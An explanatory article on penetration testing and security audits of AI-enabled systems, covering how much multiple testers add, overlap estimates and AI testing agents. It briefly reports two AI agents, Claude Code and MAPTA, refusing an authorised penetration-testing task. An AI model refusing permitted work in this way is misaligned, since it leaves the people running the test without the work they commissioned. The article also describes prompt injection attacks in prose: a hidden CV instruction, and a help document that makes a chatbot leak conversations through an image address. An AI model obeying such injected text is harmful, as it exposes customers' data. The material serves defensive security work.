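# Independent penetration tests and security audits of AI systems: what several testers add and what they miss

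## What penetration tests and security audits are, and what AI changes

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, limited in time and scope, followed by a report on how the testers did it. The aim is to find vulnerabilities before a real attacker does. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the system should prevent. A security audit is a structured outside review of a system's design, code or controls, and it may include a penetration test. Both practices are older than today's AI models, and companies now also apply them to AI-enabled systems, which combine an AI model with ordinary software, data and accounts.

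Security practitioners often advise having more than one outside party attack the same system. Each extra party costs money and needs sensitive access, so the advice is only worth following if the second tester finds something the first missed or corrects something the first got wrong.

The example below is a company chatbot that answers customers' questions on a website. It can read customer records, search a store of help documents and send email in the company's name.

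### Scans, tests, audits, red teams and bounties

The cheapest check on the chatbot is a vulnerability scan, in which an automated tool compares the servers' software versions and settings with a list of known flaws. Creasey (2017), in *A guide for running an effective Penetration Testing programme*, written for the British industry body CREST, stresses that a scan does not exploit the flaws to see where they lead. A scan would catch an unpatched web server underneath the chatbot, but not that the chatbot will email one customer's record to another if asked in the right way, since no list of known flaws covers this company's chatbot.

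A penetration tester would try that. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes testers who mimic real attacks and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities. Such a combination, called an exploit chain, lets an attacker do what no single flaw would allow.

Auditors may review a chatbot's code and permission settings without ever sending it a message. They might notice, for example, that its database account can open every table when it needs only two. Scarfone and colleagues think this kind of review is more likely than hands-on testing to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. Testers also have only a few days or weeks and avoid methods that might break things, while attackers have neither limit. Their handbook recommends combining review with hands-on testing.

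Red teaming imitates an adversary pursuing a goal, such as getting one named customer's home address. The team might ignore the chatbot and phone the help desk instead. The closest equivalent in the NIST handbook is the covert test, which senior managers approve without telling the IT staff. Covert testers usually take the easiest way in and miss many vulnerabilities, because their purpose is to show how much damage an intruder could do and whether anyone would notice. For AI models, "red teaming" has also come to mean trying to make the model misbehave. In that sense, a tester can red-team the chatbot by getting it to insult a customer, without breaking into anything.

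In a bug bounty, the company makes a standing offer to pay the first person who reports each valid vulnerability, instead of choosing testers. It pays only for results, but it cannot know how many people looked or which parts they examined.

Sellers do not use these terms consistently. CREST's *Defensible Penetration Test* (2022) acknowledges that definitions and expectations in the trade have been "inconsistent and highly fluid", partly because the same label covers tests of things as different as a mobile phone and an aircraft carrier. The scope document is therefore a better guide to what a client is buying than the name of the service.

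### How an engagement runs

The scope is the written list of what the testers may attack, by which methods, with what access and for how long. The company cannot give all the necessary permission alone, because its chatbot probably runs on a model supplier's computers and another firm may deliver the email. In *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a manual for public digital services, the UK government requires explicit consent from any supplier whose software a test will cover. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers who receive a list of internet addresses should check for themselves that the addresses belong to the client.

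The client and testers also have to agree on who pays if something breaks, and official advice conflicts. The UK manual tells departments to confirm in the agreement that the testers are not liable for disruption and will stop immediately if they cause any. The NIST handbook says outside testers should carry some of the risk, including possible liability for damage. It is safer to attack a copy of the chatbot filled with invented customer data, but copies rarely match the live system exactly, so the test will miss a permission that is too wide only on the live system.

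The next step is the threat model, a map of what is worth protecting, who might attack it and where trusted and untrusted data meet. The chatbot's threat model covers the customer records and the ability to send email that customers will believe. The attackers might include an anonymous visitor, a logged-in customer who is curious about other customers, and a stranger who never opens the chat window but can get text into something the chatbot reads. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the European standard for the security of AI systems, requires developers and operators to analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI, and to revisit the analysis when they change a setting.

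Testers then gather information, a stage they call reconnaissance. On an ordinary network, they search public records, find out which machines respond and note the software versions. They can also question a chatbot directly. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025), a penetration tester's account of such work, describes prompts designed to reveal which model is in use, what data it draws on and what functions it can call. Testers most want the system prompt, the company's hidden instructions for how the model should behave, because it often reveals the chatbot's restrictions and what it has access to.

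The main task in a penetration test is trying to exploit each suspected flaw. A successful attempt often improves the testers' position only slightly, and they then look for more flaws from there. Scarfone and colleagues draw this as a loop between discovery and attack. A tester might learn from the system prompt that the chatbot can search by surname, use that to pull up a second (invented) customer's record, and then have the chatbot email it to an outside address. A careful tester stops after one such email because it is enough to show that the attack works.

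Each confirmed vulnerability, or valid finding, gets a severity rating. Testing firms commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow. A wrong finding is called a false positive, and automated scans produce many of them. Under the UK manual, the report should include a summary that non-technical managers can follow and enough detail for engineers to decide what to repair first. Departments under the manual should also handle the report as sensitive, because it describes how to break into the system.

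The company fixes what it can, and somebody checks the fixes in a retest. Scarfone and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when one person both assesses a system and repairs it. A retest is easy to leave out of the contract. Claranet's *Cyber Security Service Description* (2024), a testing firm's offer to British public bodies, lists it under its own heading, alongside the scoping document and the authority to test. Even a successful retest shows only that the reported flaws were fixed. One of the difficulties Creasey lists for clients is assuming that a system is "secure" once they have fixed what the test found.

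### What the testers know beforehand

The same testers can reach quite different results depending on what the client tells them. The industry classifies tests by this information as black, grey or white box, as in O'Reilly's *Procuring Penetration Testing Services*.

In a black box test, the testers have no inside knowledge. They get the address of the website and a chat window, like any visitor. In a grey box test, they get some inside knowledge or access. They might be given two customer accounts, so that they can try to reach one from the other, and a list of the tools the chatbot can use. In a white box test, they have full access to the code, and for an AI-enabled system their access should also cover the system prompt, the permission settings and the logs.

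| | What the chatbot's testers receive | What this suits |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The public website | Seeing what a stranger could do in the time allowed |
| Grey box | Ordinary accounts, some documentation | Checking whether one customer can reach another's data |
| White box | Code, system prompt, permissions, logs | Finding as many flaws as possible, and their causes |

Black box testing most closely reproduces an outside attacker's starting point, but it is the least realistic about time, because a patient attacker can spend months learning what the client could have told the testers in an hour. If the same people will test from both outside and inside, Scarfone and colleagues advise doing the outside test first, because testers who have seen a network diagram can no longer start with only an outsider's knowledge.

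### What the AI model adds

A chatbot still has a web server, a login page and a database, any of which can have the usual flaws. The model adds new ones. The best known is prompt injection, in which an AI model obeys text placed in a web page, email or file as if its user had written it. Practitioners also use the term when a user types such text straight into the chat window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well do so.

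That title compares prompt injection with a much older attack on databases, in which an intruder types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can stop the older attack completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. They receive the company's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of a stranger's email as one run of text, and predict what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and wants designers to limit what a successful injection can do.

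Nearly every chatbot is open to prompt injection, so a useful finding tells the client what an injected instruction can reach, which depends on the chatbot's tools and permissions. Rey demonstrates the problem with a model that has broad database access. A customer who is allowed to see only a few basic tables persuades the model to fetch other customers' transactions. This works because the model's permissions are too broad, even though the customer's are set correctly. David C passes on a rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A chatbot reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open customer records, which is safe but makes it much less helpful.

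Retrieved documents give an attacker another way in if outsiders can add to the chatbot's store of help documents. In an attack that Rey walks through, one document contains an instruction to end each answer with an image and to write the conversation into the image's web address. When a customer later asks a question, the chatbot retrieves the document and follows the instruction. The customer's browser then requests the image from the attacker's server, which sends the conversation there as part of the address without the customer clicking anything. An ordinary web setting that restricts where a page may load images from would have blocked that request, which is one reason testers of AI-enabled systems also need conventional web skills.

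Model outputs also vary between runs. A tester can send a chatbot the same malicious text twice and see it refuse once and comply once. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore recommends trying each attack many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 93% chance in twenty-five.

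Even if an attack fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred straight failures, it could still be as high as about 3%, which is a lot if an attacker can automate the attempts. So a report on the chatbot should give success rates and the number of attempts behind them, whereas a report on a conventional flaw could just record that the attack worked.

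A real attacker would also do more than repeat one attack. CAISI argues that testers have to design new attacks for each model, since resistance to old ones shows little about that model's own weak points. Retests need new attacks too. A company might "fix" a prompt injection by blocking the exact phrase in the report, but David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase it. A tester who replays only the original wording will then pass a chatbot that is as vulnerable as before.

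Finally, the company may not control the model. Many companies rent one, and when the supplier updates it, the chatbot is no longer quite the one the testers examined, even if the company has not changed its own code. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it doesn't define "major". It also suggests that developers offer operators numbered versions and early access. A test report should at least record which version of the model the testers attacked.

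### Why more than one tester, and independent of whom

Official guidance mostly asks for independent testers but is vaguer about how many. ETSI says developers and operators "should use independent security testers" with relevant technical skills. This is a recommendation, and a single firm would satisfy it. The UK government's earlier *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* contains the same line. The argument for using several parties comes largely from practitioners and consultancies, some of whom sell the tests.

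Advocates of using several outside testers give three reasons. First, people who build a system share assumptions about it and tend to overlook the same things. The US National Security Agency recommended outside audits and penetration tests of AI systems on these grounds in 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. Second, testers differ in skill, tools and habits. EY's *Rotating penetration testing providers* argues for bringing in new firms for this reason. Third, a client with only one report can hardly tell whether it is short because the system is sound or because the testers were poor. The trade outlet SecurityBrief UK mentions the chance to compare firms as a motive for switching. People disagree about whether clients should change firms on a schedule, and the rules for payment cards and for EU banks bear on that question.

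"Independent" has two meanings here. Testers are independent of the client if they did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. An outside firm is more independent in this sense than the client's own engineers, though the client still pays the firm and sets the scope. Testers are independent of each other if one tester's work does not shape another's. Two outside firms can be independent of the client but not of each other, if they use the same checklist or one starts from the other's report. Two in-house teams working separately are independent of each other but not of the client.

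The difference affects how much a second tester adds. Say the chatbot has twenty vulnerabilities and two firms find ten each. If the two sets are unrelated, the firms will together find fifteen on average, with five found by both. If both firms run the same tools in the same order, they may find the same ten, and the company will have paid for a second test that found nothing new. SecurityBrief UK therefore advises giving a new firm only the absolutely necessary information about earlier tests. The drawback is that the new firm will spend part of its time rediscovering vulnerabilities the company has not yet fixed.

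## Thirty reviewers and seven known flaws: how much one tester misses

Nobody knows every flaw in a live system, so the cleanest measurements of what a tester misses come from experiments on software whose flaws the researchers already know. In one experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. SQL injection is the old attack on databases that David C compares with prompt injection.

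None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation on the same experiment, reports low overall effectiveness and large differences between reviewers. Education did not explain those differences either, so a client could not have picked out the good reviewers from their CVs.

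None of the thirty reviewers found all seven flaws, but even a good reviewer would usually miss at least one. Someone who finds each flaw 70% of the time, independently, has only an 8% chance of finding all seven. Among thirty such reviewers, though, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds them all. Either the typical detection rate was below about 70%, or one or two of the flaws were much harder to find than the rest. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that Edmundson and colleagues, who ran the experiment, thought manual code review could be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

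The reviewers were developers, not professional penetration testers, and they read code instead of attacking a running system, so their detection rate is weak evidence of what a specialist firm would achieve.

The instructions reviewers get also matter a lot. Braz and colleagues had 150 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, review a code change containing two vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. Participants told to look for security problems were about eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those told only to review the code. Adding a security checklist to that instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. A reviewer's detection rate therefore depends on the task they were given, and can be much lower with vaguer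 instructions.

### What a second or fifth tester should add

The formula for repeated prompt injection attempts also applies to testers. If each of k testers independently has probability p of finding a given vulnerability, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each of five testers has a 30% chance of finding a given vulnerability, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they find about 83% of vulnerabilities. This is an optimistic estimate of the benefit of hiring several firms, and it assumes every vulnerability is equally hard to find.

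Real vulnerabilities aren't all equally easy to find. Suppose a tester has a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability in the easy half and a 10% chance of finding each one in the hard half. One tester still finds 30% on average. Five testers find 97% of the easy half but only 41% of the hard half, or 69% overall. It takes about ten testers to find as many as five would if all the vulnerabilities were equally easy to find.

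The loss comes from overlap. Two testers both find a given vulnerability with probability p², so their overlap is the average of p² across the vulnerabilities. If p is 0.3 throughout, the overlap is 9% and the second tester adds 21 percentage points. In the mixed case, the overlap is the average of 0.25 and 0.01, or 13%, so the second tester adds 17 points. Any spread in difficulty raises the average of p² and leaves less for the second tester to add.

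Shared habits have the same effect, and it can be much larger. If every tester uses the same checklist, which covers 60% of the vulnerabilities, and each finds half of those and nothing else, one tester again averages 30%. Five together find 58%, and a hundred could not find more than 60%.

| Number of testers | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard | One shared checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
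| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 60% |

If each of the five testers instead had a separate checklist covering a random 60% of the vulnerabilities, they would together find 83% again. The individual testers are equally good in both cases, so a client who compares firms only on skill would not notice the difference.

Testers can also share blind spots without sharing a checklist or talking to each other. Two firms may have hired from the same training courses and bought the same scanner, and both will probably start with the login page. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from a university course on software security. Thirteen student teams, working independently, wrote more than 390 test cases for the same application. Many duplicated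 each other because the teams mostly chose the easier security concepts. After removing duplicates and poor tests, the researchers kept 86 and wrote another 45 to cover more of what the students had left out.

### Another person or another method

In that study, Elder and colleagues mainly wanted to compare methods. They applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code, which clinics and hospitals use in several countries. In systematic manual testing, people write test cases in advance, here from a published security standard, and carry them out. In exploratory manual testing, people improvise, and here 62 students did so for three hours each. Dynamic scanning tools automatically send malformed input to the running application. Static analysis tools search the source code for patterns that suggest a vulnerability.

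| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, more severe | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Dynamic scanning (two tools) | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis (two tools) | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| All four together | 1,033 | 329 | |

Only 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities were found with more than one technique. The only one found with all four was that the server's default error pages revealed sensitive information about the system.

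Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but the total overstates how well it did. For example, the tools reported 220 functions that all lacked the same setting, which the researchers rated as less severe. Exploratory testing found the most severe vulnerabilities, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws, in which the application treats an attacker's input as code or commands. Systematic testing found far fewer, but it was the only technique to find vulnerabilities in all nine risk categories the study covered.

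Together, the 62 students spent about 186 hours and found 165 of the 329 severe vulnerabilities, about half. Static analysis found about 140 of the rest. A sixty-third student, with three hours and no access to the source code, would surely have added much less than this new method did. Elder and colleagues did not test this directly, and the effort was not equal, since running each static tool and checking its output took more than 20 hours. They also studied only one application, and most of the students had little security experience before the course.

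Even tools that use the same method can find different flaws. The two static analysis tools had just ten findings in common, and one found 58 injection flaws while the other found none. The second tool was well worth having because its makers had given it different rules. Two penetration testing firms might differ as much, or they might not, and a client can only find out by asking how they work.

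The Berkeley dissertation examined nine programs written to the same specification and similarly concluded that manual code review and black box penetration testing complement each other. For the company chatbot in the previous section, this would favour having one party attack the chat window and another read the permission settings, before paying a second firm to attack the chat window.

### Asking an AI model to look again

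Repeating a test eight times with a human tester is expensive, and the tester remembers the earlier attempts. An AI model can repeat the test cheaply, starting each new session with no memory of the last. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), published in November, reports detailed measurements from repeated tests of this kind. They cover ordinary programming errors, not security vulnerabilities, so they are better evidence of how findings accumulate over repeated reviews than of how well AI models find security flaws.

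Dong had a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write short Python functions, then ran two sets of tests on each, one visible to the model and one hidden from it. Functions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and Dong kept all 110 of these, along with 150 that passed both. The sample is hard because every defect had already survived one round of testing. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reviewed each function eight times in separate sessions, each time giving a verdict on whether to block it.

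One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions on average, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If every defect had been equally hard to catch and the readings had been independent, the formula for k testers would give 60%. The actual figure was half that, so the model must have kept catching many of the same defects and missing many of the same ones. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, because 17 of the defects were caught in exactly one of the eight readings, and leaving out any one reading would lose about two of them on average.

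Repeated readings also produced more false alarms. The model blocked 16.0% of the correct functions at least once in eight readings, compared with about 4.5% in a single reading. "Correct" here means only that a function passed the hidden tests, which may be incomplete. When Dong later checked a new batch of 20 such false alarms, two identified inputs on which the function did behave differently from the reference solution.

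Pooling twenty readings from three groups of models raised both rates, to 48.2% of the defects caught and 36.0% of the correct functions blocked. Eight of the twenty came from an Anthropic model running at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time. Together, the eight caught only 1.8 percentage points more of the defects than one of them alone. Dong suggests counting them as roughly one reading, which would reduce the total from twenty to about thirteen.

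So no fixed number of runs of one model equals one separate tester. Extra runs can add almost nothing or be fairly useful, depending on how much randomness the operator allows. Even with plenty of randomness, the runs share the same training and instructions, so they are closer to one tester returning on different days than to several testers. Two of Dong's three groups came from the same company, so the pooled figure may understate what more varied models could do.

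Changing the instructions improved detection more than adding models did. When Dong added one sentence telling the OpenAI model to look for what the visible tests did not cover, eight readings caught 60.9% of the defects and blocked 36.7% of the correct functions. The mixed pool caught 48.2% of the defects, with almost the same rate of false alarms and more than twice as many readings. Dong did not design the experiments for this comparison, but the result fits what Braz and colleagues saw in people.

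Some defects were missed for a reason that adding readers could not easily fix. Together, the twenty readings missed 57 of the 110 defects. Two AI models that Dong used as judges agreed that in 44 of these cases, the task description never settled what the function should do. One of the judges had also helped run the study, and no human checked the ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain. Forty readings by six groups of models still missed 32 defects. Penetration testers can have a similar problem. If the client hasn't told them which staff are allowed to see which customer records, five firms may each see the chatbot reveal a record without realizing that it shouldn't have.

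### Repeated AI runs on real vulnerabilities

Security researchers have started to run similar experiments on real vulnerabilities. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software on the code of a gateway that passes requests to language models. The vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised them. The researchers confirmed 265 distinct flaws across all the combinations. The best combination found 60.4% of these in two runs, and about 38 flaws came from one model only. Some cheaper models found flaws that more expensive ones missed.

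They also measured how similar two runs of the same model were by dividing the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either. The result ranged from 0.35, where about two thirds of the flaws turned up in only one run, to 0.83, where the second run mostly repeated the first.

The 60.4% is a share of what the 24 combinations found, and nobody knows how many flaws all of them missed. Such percentages always look better than a true detection rate. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports another example, in which ten runs of one small model produced 243 distinct findings. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, any three runs recovered 76% of the total, but that total includes only what the ten runs reported. The paper also warns that more findings need not mean a proportionally higher detection rate. Estimating how many flaws nobody found takes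 further assumptions, which are easier to examine in the university network test in the next section.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells code scanners, gives a less favourable picture of repetition. Of the known vulnerabilities that the models found, 85% appeared in all five identical runs, so running the models again added few known flaws. The extra runs did add other reports, about half of which appeared in only one run. However, the known vulnerabilities were ones that Snyk's own scanner detects, and these are probably on the easy side. The benchmark thus mostly measured the easy half of the earlier example, where a second look finds little more, while Dong's defects were mostly from the hard half.

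### Paying for the extra reports

Each extra tester also adds false positives, which somebody has to check. In Elder and colleagues' study, one of the two dynamic scanners raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were wrong. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents examine code together. The system flagged 86 of 102 samples in which the vulnerability had already been fixed. A tester like that would be of little use for retests, since it would usually report the flaw even after the company had repaired it.

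Longer reports are not reliably better either. The link between real and false findings among the thirty developers suggests that some people report more of what they suspect. Dong shows how much this reporting threshold can matter, using a larger Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight readings caught 4 of the 110 defects when Dong counted only the problems the model considered serious enough to block the code. The same readings caught 59.1% when every problem it mentioned counted, but the share of correct functions it flagged rose from 3.3% to 34.0%. The model did far worse than GPT-5.6 Terra on the strict count and far better on the loose one. A client who compares two firms by the number of findings could therefore be comparing only how willing each is to report a doubtful one. *HoF-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for AI scanners, recommends publishing the combined results of repeated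 runs together with the number of findings that people then had to review.

Acting only on vulnerabilities that at least two testers report reduces the checking needed but loses much of the benefit of having several testers. With five independent testers and p = 0.3, at least one of them finds 83% of the vulnerabilities, but two or more find only 47%. The discarded findings would include most of the hard ones, which are the reason for hiring a fifth tester. Checking each report separately keeps them. Galea Curmi and Wilde, for example, had each model recheck its own findings, then put the remaining ones through a separate source code review and tried to demonstrate the attack in an isolated copy of the system. A human penetration tester who exploits each flaw before reporting it does much of this checking for the client, which accounts for some of the higher price of a manual test.

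## Ten professionals and several AI agents on one university network

The systems that clients pay professionals to attack are usually large and live, with an unknown number of flaws, unlike the thirty developers' small program. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to attack the same university network separately. They gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, a new agent they built.

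The network served the computer science department of a large research university. It had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) on 12 subnets, or sections, five of them reachable only through a private connection. The university already ran a basic scan for known flaws every month.

Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and an identical machine to attack from, and worked for up to ten hours over four days. Nine of the ten listed professional certifications, and several had found serious flaws in widely used software.

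The researchers scored each valid finding on severity, from 1 point to 8, and added points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost the exploitation points and a little more. A critical flaw rated 4 for both kinds of difficulty was worth 16 points if exploited and 11.2 if only confirmed. This penalty affected the ranking considerably. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest severity score, but came fourth. The scores imply that this tester exploited only three of the 13, and most of the others were outdated programs with published flaws. A client who mainly wants a list of things to repair might have preferred that report to the winner's.

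### How little the professionals overlapped

The ten professionals found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities between them, from 3 to 13 each, and everyone found at least one critical flaw. Most found the same two vulnerabilities. One let anyone control a set of Windows machines without a password, through a remote-access device called TinyPilot. The other was a Dell server controller that still had its factory password. Most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

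The paper's results table suggests that about 69 of the professionals' 71 reports were valid. The valid reports covered 49 distinct flaws, so roughly 20 were duplicates. The best individual found 13 flaws, or 27% of the total, and the average was 6.9, or 14%. A client who hired only one of the professionals would have missed at least 36 of the 49 flaws.

Lin and colleagues also list every finding with its tester and difficulty ratings. Matching the entries by title and rating gives the same total of 49 flaws, about 40 of which were each found by only one tester. The table below shows what smaller groups would have found, based on these matches and averaged over every possible choice of testers.

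| Professionals | Hours, at most | Distinct flaws found | Added by the last tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 18.0 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 27.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.0 | 4.0 |

The tenth tester here still added four new flaws out of about seven valid findings, whereas in the earlier example with a 30% detection rate, even the fifth tester added little. The 49 flaws are only those that these ten people found, so the testers' true detection rates were lower than the percentages above.

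A second tester can also correct the first one's severity rating. One professional reported that outsiders could read a directory of about 27,000 users, but rated the flaw as informational. Another professional who found it rated it high, and the researchers rated it critical. A client with only the first report might have left the directory open. Another tester noticed a directory server early on and made a note to look at it later, but never did. That tester ranked third overall, so the miss had little to do with skill.

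### What ARTEMIS found and missed

Most of the existing agents did badly. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while still mapping the network. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and two versions of CyAgent stopped in under two hours. Each had four valid findings, mostly of the kind a scanner reports.

The ARTEMIS software lets AI models work on such a task for much longer. A supervising model keeps a to-do list and hands the tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarises its progress and starts a new session. Lin and colleagues ran one version with GPT-5 throughout and another with a mixture of models from three companies. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

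The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid, a false positive rate of 18%. The GPT-5 version came seventh, also with 11 reports, of which four were wrong (36%) and one was a duplicate. Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. In one false report, ARTEMIS took the server's success code to mean that a factory password had worked. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen immediately.

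ARTEMIS's difficulty with graphical interfaces also made it miss one of the easiest flaws on the network. Eight of the ten professionals found the remote-control flaw in the TinyPilot devices, which they could exploit by opening a web page and using the mouse and keyboard. ARTEMIS found the devices but reported only minor configuration errors on them before moving on.

Working from the command line also helped ARTEMIS get into an older Dell controller. The controller's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open its login page, and the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS set a command-line tool to ignore the problem and logged in with the factory password.

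Judging by the titles, about six of the mixed version's nine valid findings were not among the professionals' 49. One was an open file server that, according to the agent's report, was already hosting malware. If the trend in the table had continued, an eleventh professional would have added slightly fewer than four new findings. ARTEMIS therefore seems to have been at least as useful as one more professional, though this is based on a single run and on matching short titles.

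The researchers also tested whether ARTEMIS could find flaws it had missed. They took four that professionals had found and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, from a fairly full description to just the host's name, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found the intended flaw in eight of the 20 attempts, and each of the four at least once. It could evidently exploit these flaws but often failed to notice them. In several failed attempts, it submitted other, minor flaws on the same host.

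The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour in model fees and the mixed version $59. Lin and colleagues compare these fees with the average US penetration tester's salary of about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour. The mixed version, which came second, cost about as much as a salaried professional. The fees don't include the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, or the university employee who monitored the network.

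### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

We can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to count frogs in a pond. They catch, mark and release some frogs, then later check how many in a second catch have marks. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested trying this on software vulnerabilities by commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of the same target.

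Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team found a third of the flaws on the second team's list. If that list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's 20 are also a third of the total, so the total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two teams found 30 distinct flaws, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither has found.

With so few shared findings, chance can change the estimate a lot. One more shared flaw would lower it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75. Geer recommends adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. This gives 55 here, and it still gives an estimate when the teams share no findings.

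The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams choose where to look independently. Both assumptions are usually false, so the estimate can be far too low or far too high.

The estimate is too low when both teams find the easy flaws. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard flaws, two teams would each find 30 out of 100 on average and share 13, so the estimate would be 69. The client would think 22 flaws remained after the two tests, when there would be 53. With the shared checklist, which covers only 60 of the flaws, the teams would share 15, so the estimate would be 60 and leave out the 40 flaws outside the checklist.

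The estimate is too high when the teams specialise. If there are 50 flaws in the web pages and 50 in the network, and one team has a 50% chance of finding each web flaw and a 10% chance of finding each network flaw, while the other team has the reverse, each team again finds 30 of the 100. But only five of those flaws are found by both teams, so the estimate is 180. A client who sees two reports with 30 findings each cannot tell from the counts which of these cases applies.

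Unchecked reports also raise the estimate, because a false positive adds to one team's list but almost never appears on the other's. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes the same problem in animal counts, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" individuals that nobody catches again. ARTEMIS's GPT-5 version submitted ten different reports, six of them valid. Using all ten as the second list would have made the estimate two thirds too high.

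Lin and colleagues did not estimate the number of unseen flaws, but their list of findings shows how unstable the method is. The two professionals with 13 findings each had none in common, so the simple formula gives no estimate and Geer's version gives 195 flaws in total. Another pair found eight and seven flaws and shared three, which gives a total of about 19, although the whole group found 49. If the ten are split into odd-numbered and even-numbered teams of five, the teams found 27 and 28 flaws and shared six. The simple formula then gives 126 and Geer's gives 115.

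Even this larger comparison has errors in both directions. The two flaws that most people found account for a third of the overlap, which lowers the estimate. But the network was so large that people often missed each other's findings because they were looking at different machines, which raises it. The university also began repairing flaws as reports came in, so later testers could not find those. The total was very probably well above 49, since ARTEMIS alone found about six more, but 115 is only a rough guess.

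Geer describes a 1993 study by Vander Wiel and Votta that sought to reduce these errors in reviews of software designs. They simulated reviews with flaws of unequal difficulty and recommended grouping flaws that are about equally easy to find, then making a separate estimate for each group. This would help a testing client only if both teams found some of the same flaws in every group, and they usually have too few hard flaws in common.

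DevelopSense, a software testing consultancy, objects to the whole idea because testers learn as they work, so one discovery leads to several similar ones. For example, the professional who came fourth had nine findings about outdated software, which probably reflect one good idea more than nine separate discoveries. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, also objects, arguing from the theory of computation that nobody can ever list all the flaws in ordinary software and that the supply is practically unlimited. He would rather spend money on fast repairs and on systems that can withstand an attack.

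If Spring is right, the two-team estimate is still useful, but it covers only the flaws that similar teams could find under similar conditions. It is a poor guide to what an attacker with different skills or a year to spare could find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that such an estimate applies to code that stays the same, and may be of little use if developers are quickly adding new flaws. The estimate is probably safest as a warning. If two competent teams test the same small system and find almost none of the same flaws, a third test would very likely find more. Heavy overlap is less reliable as a sign that few flaws remain, because two teams with the same habits would produce it too.

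### More testers or more hours

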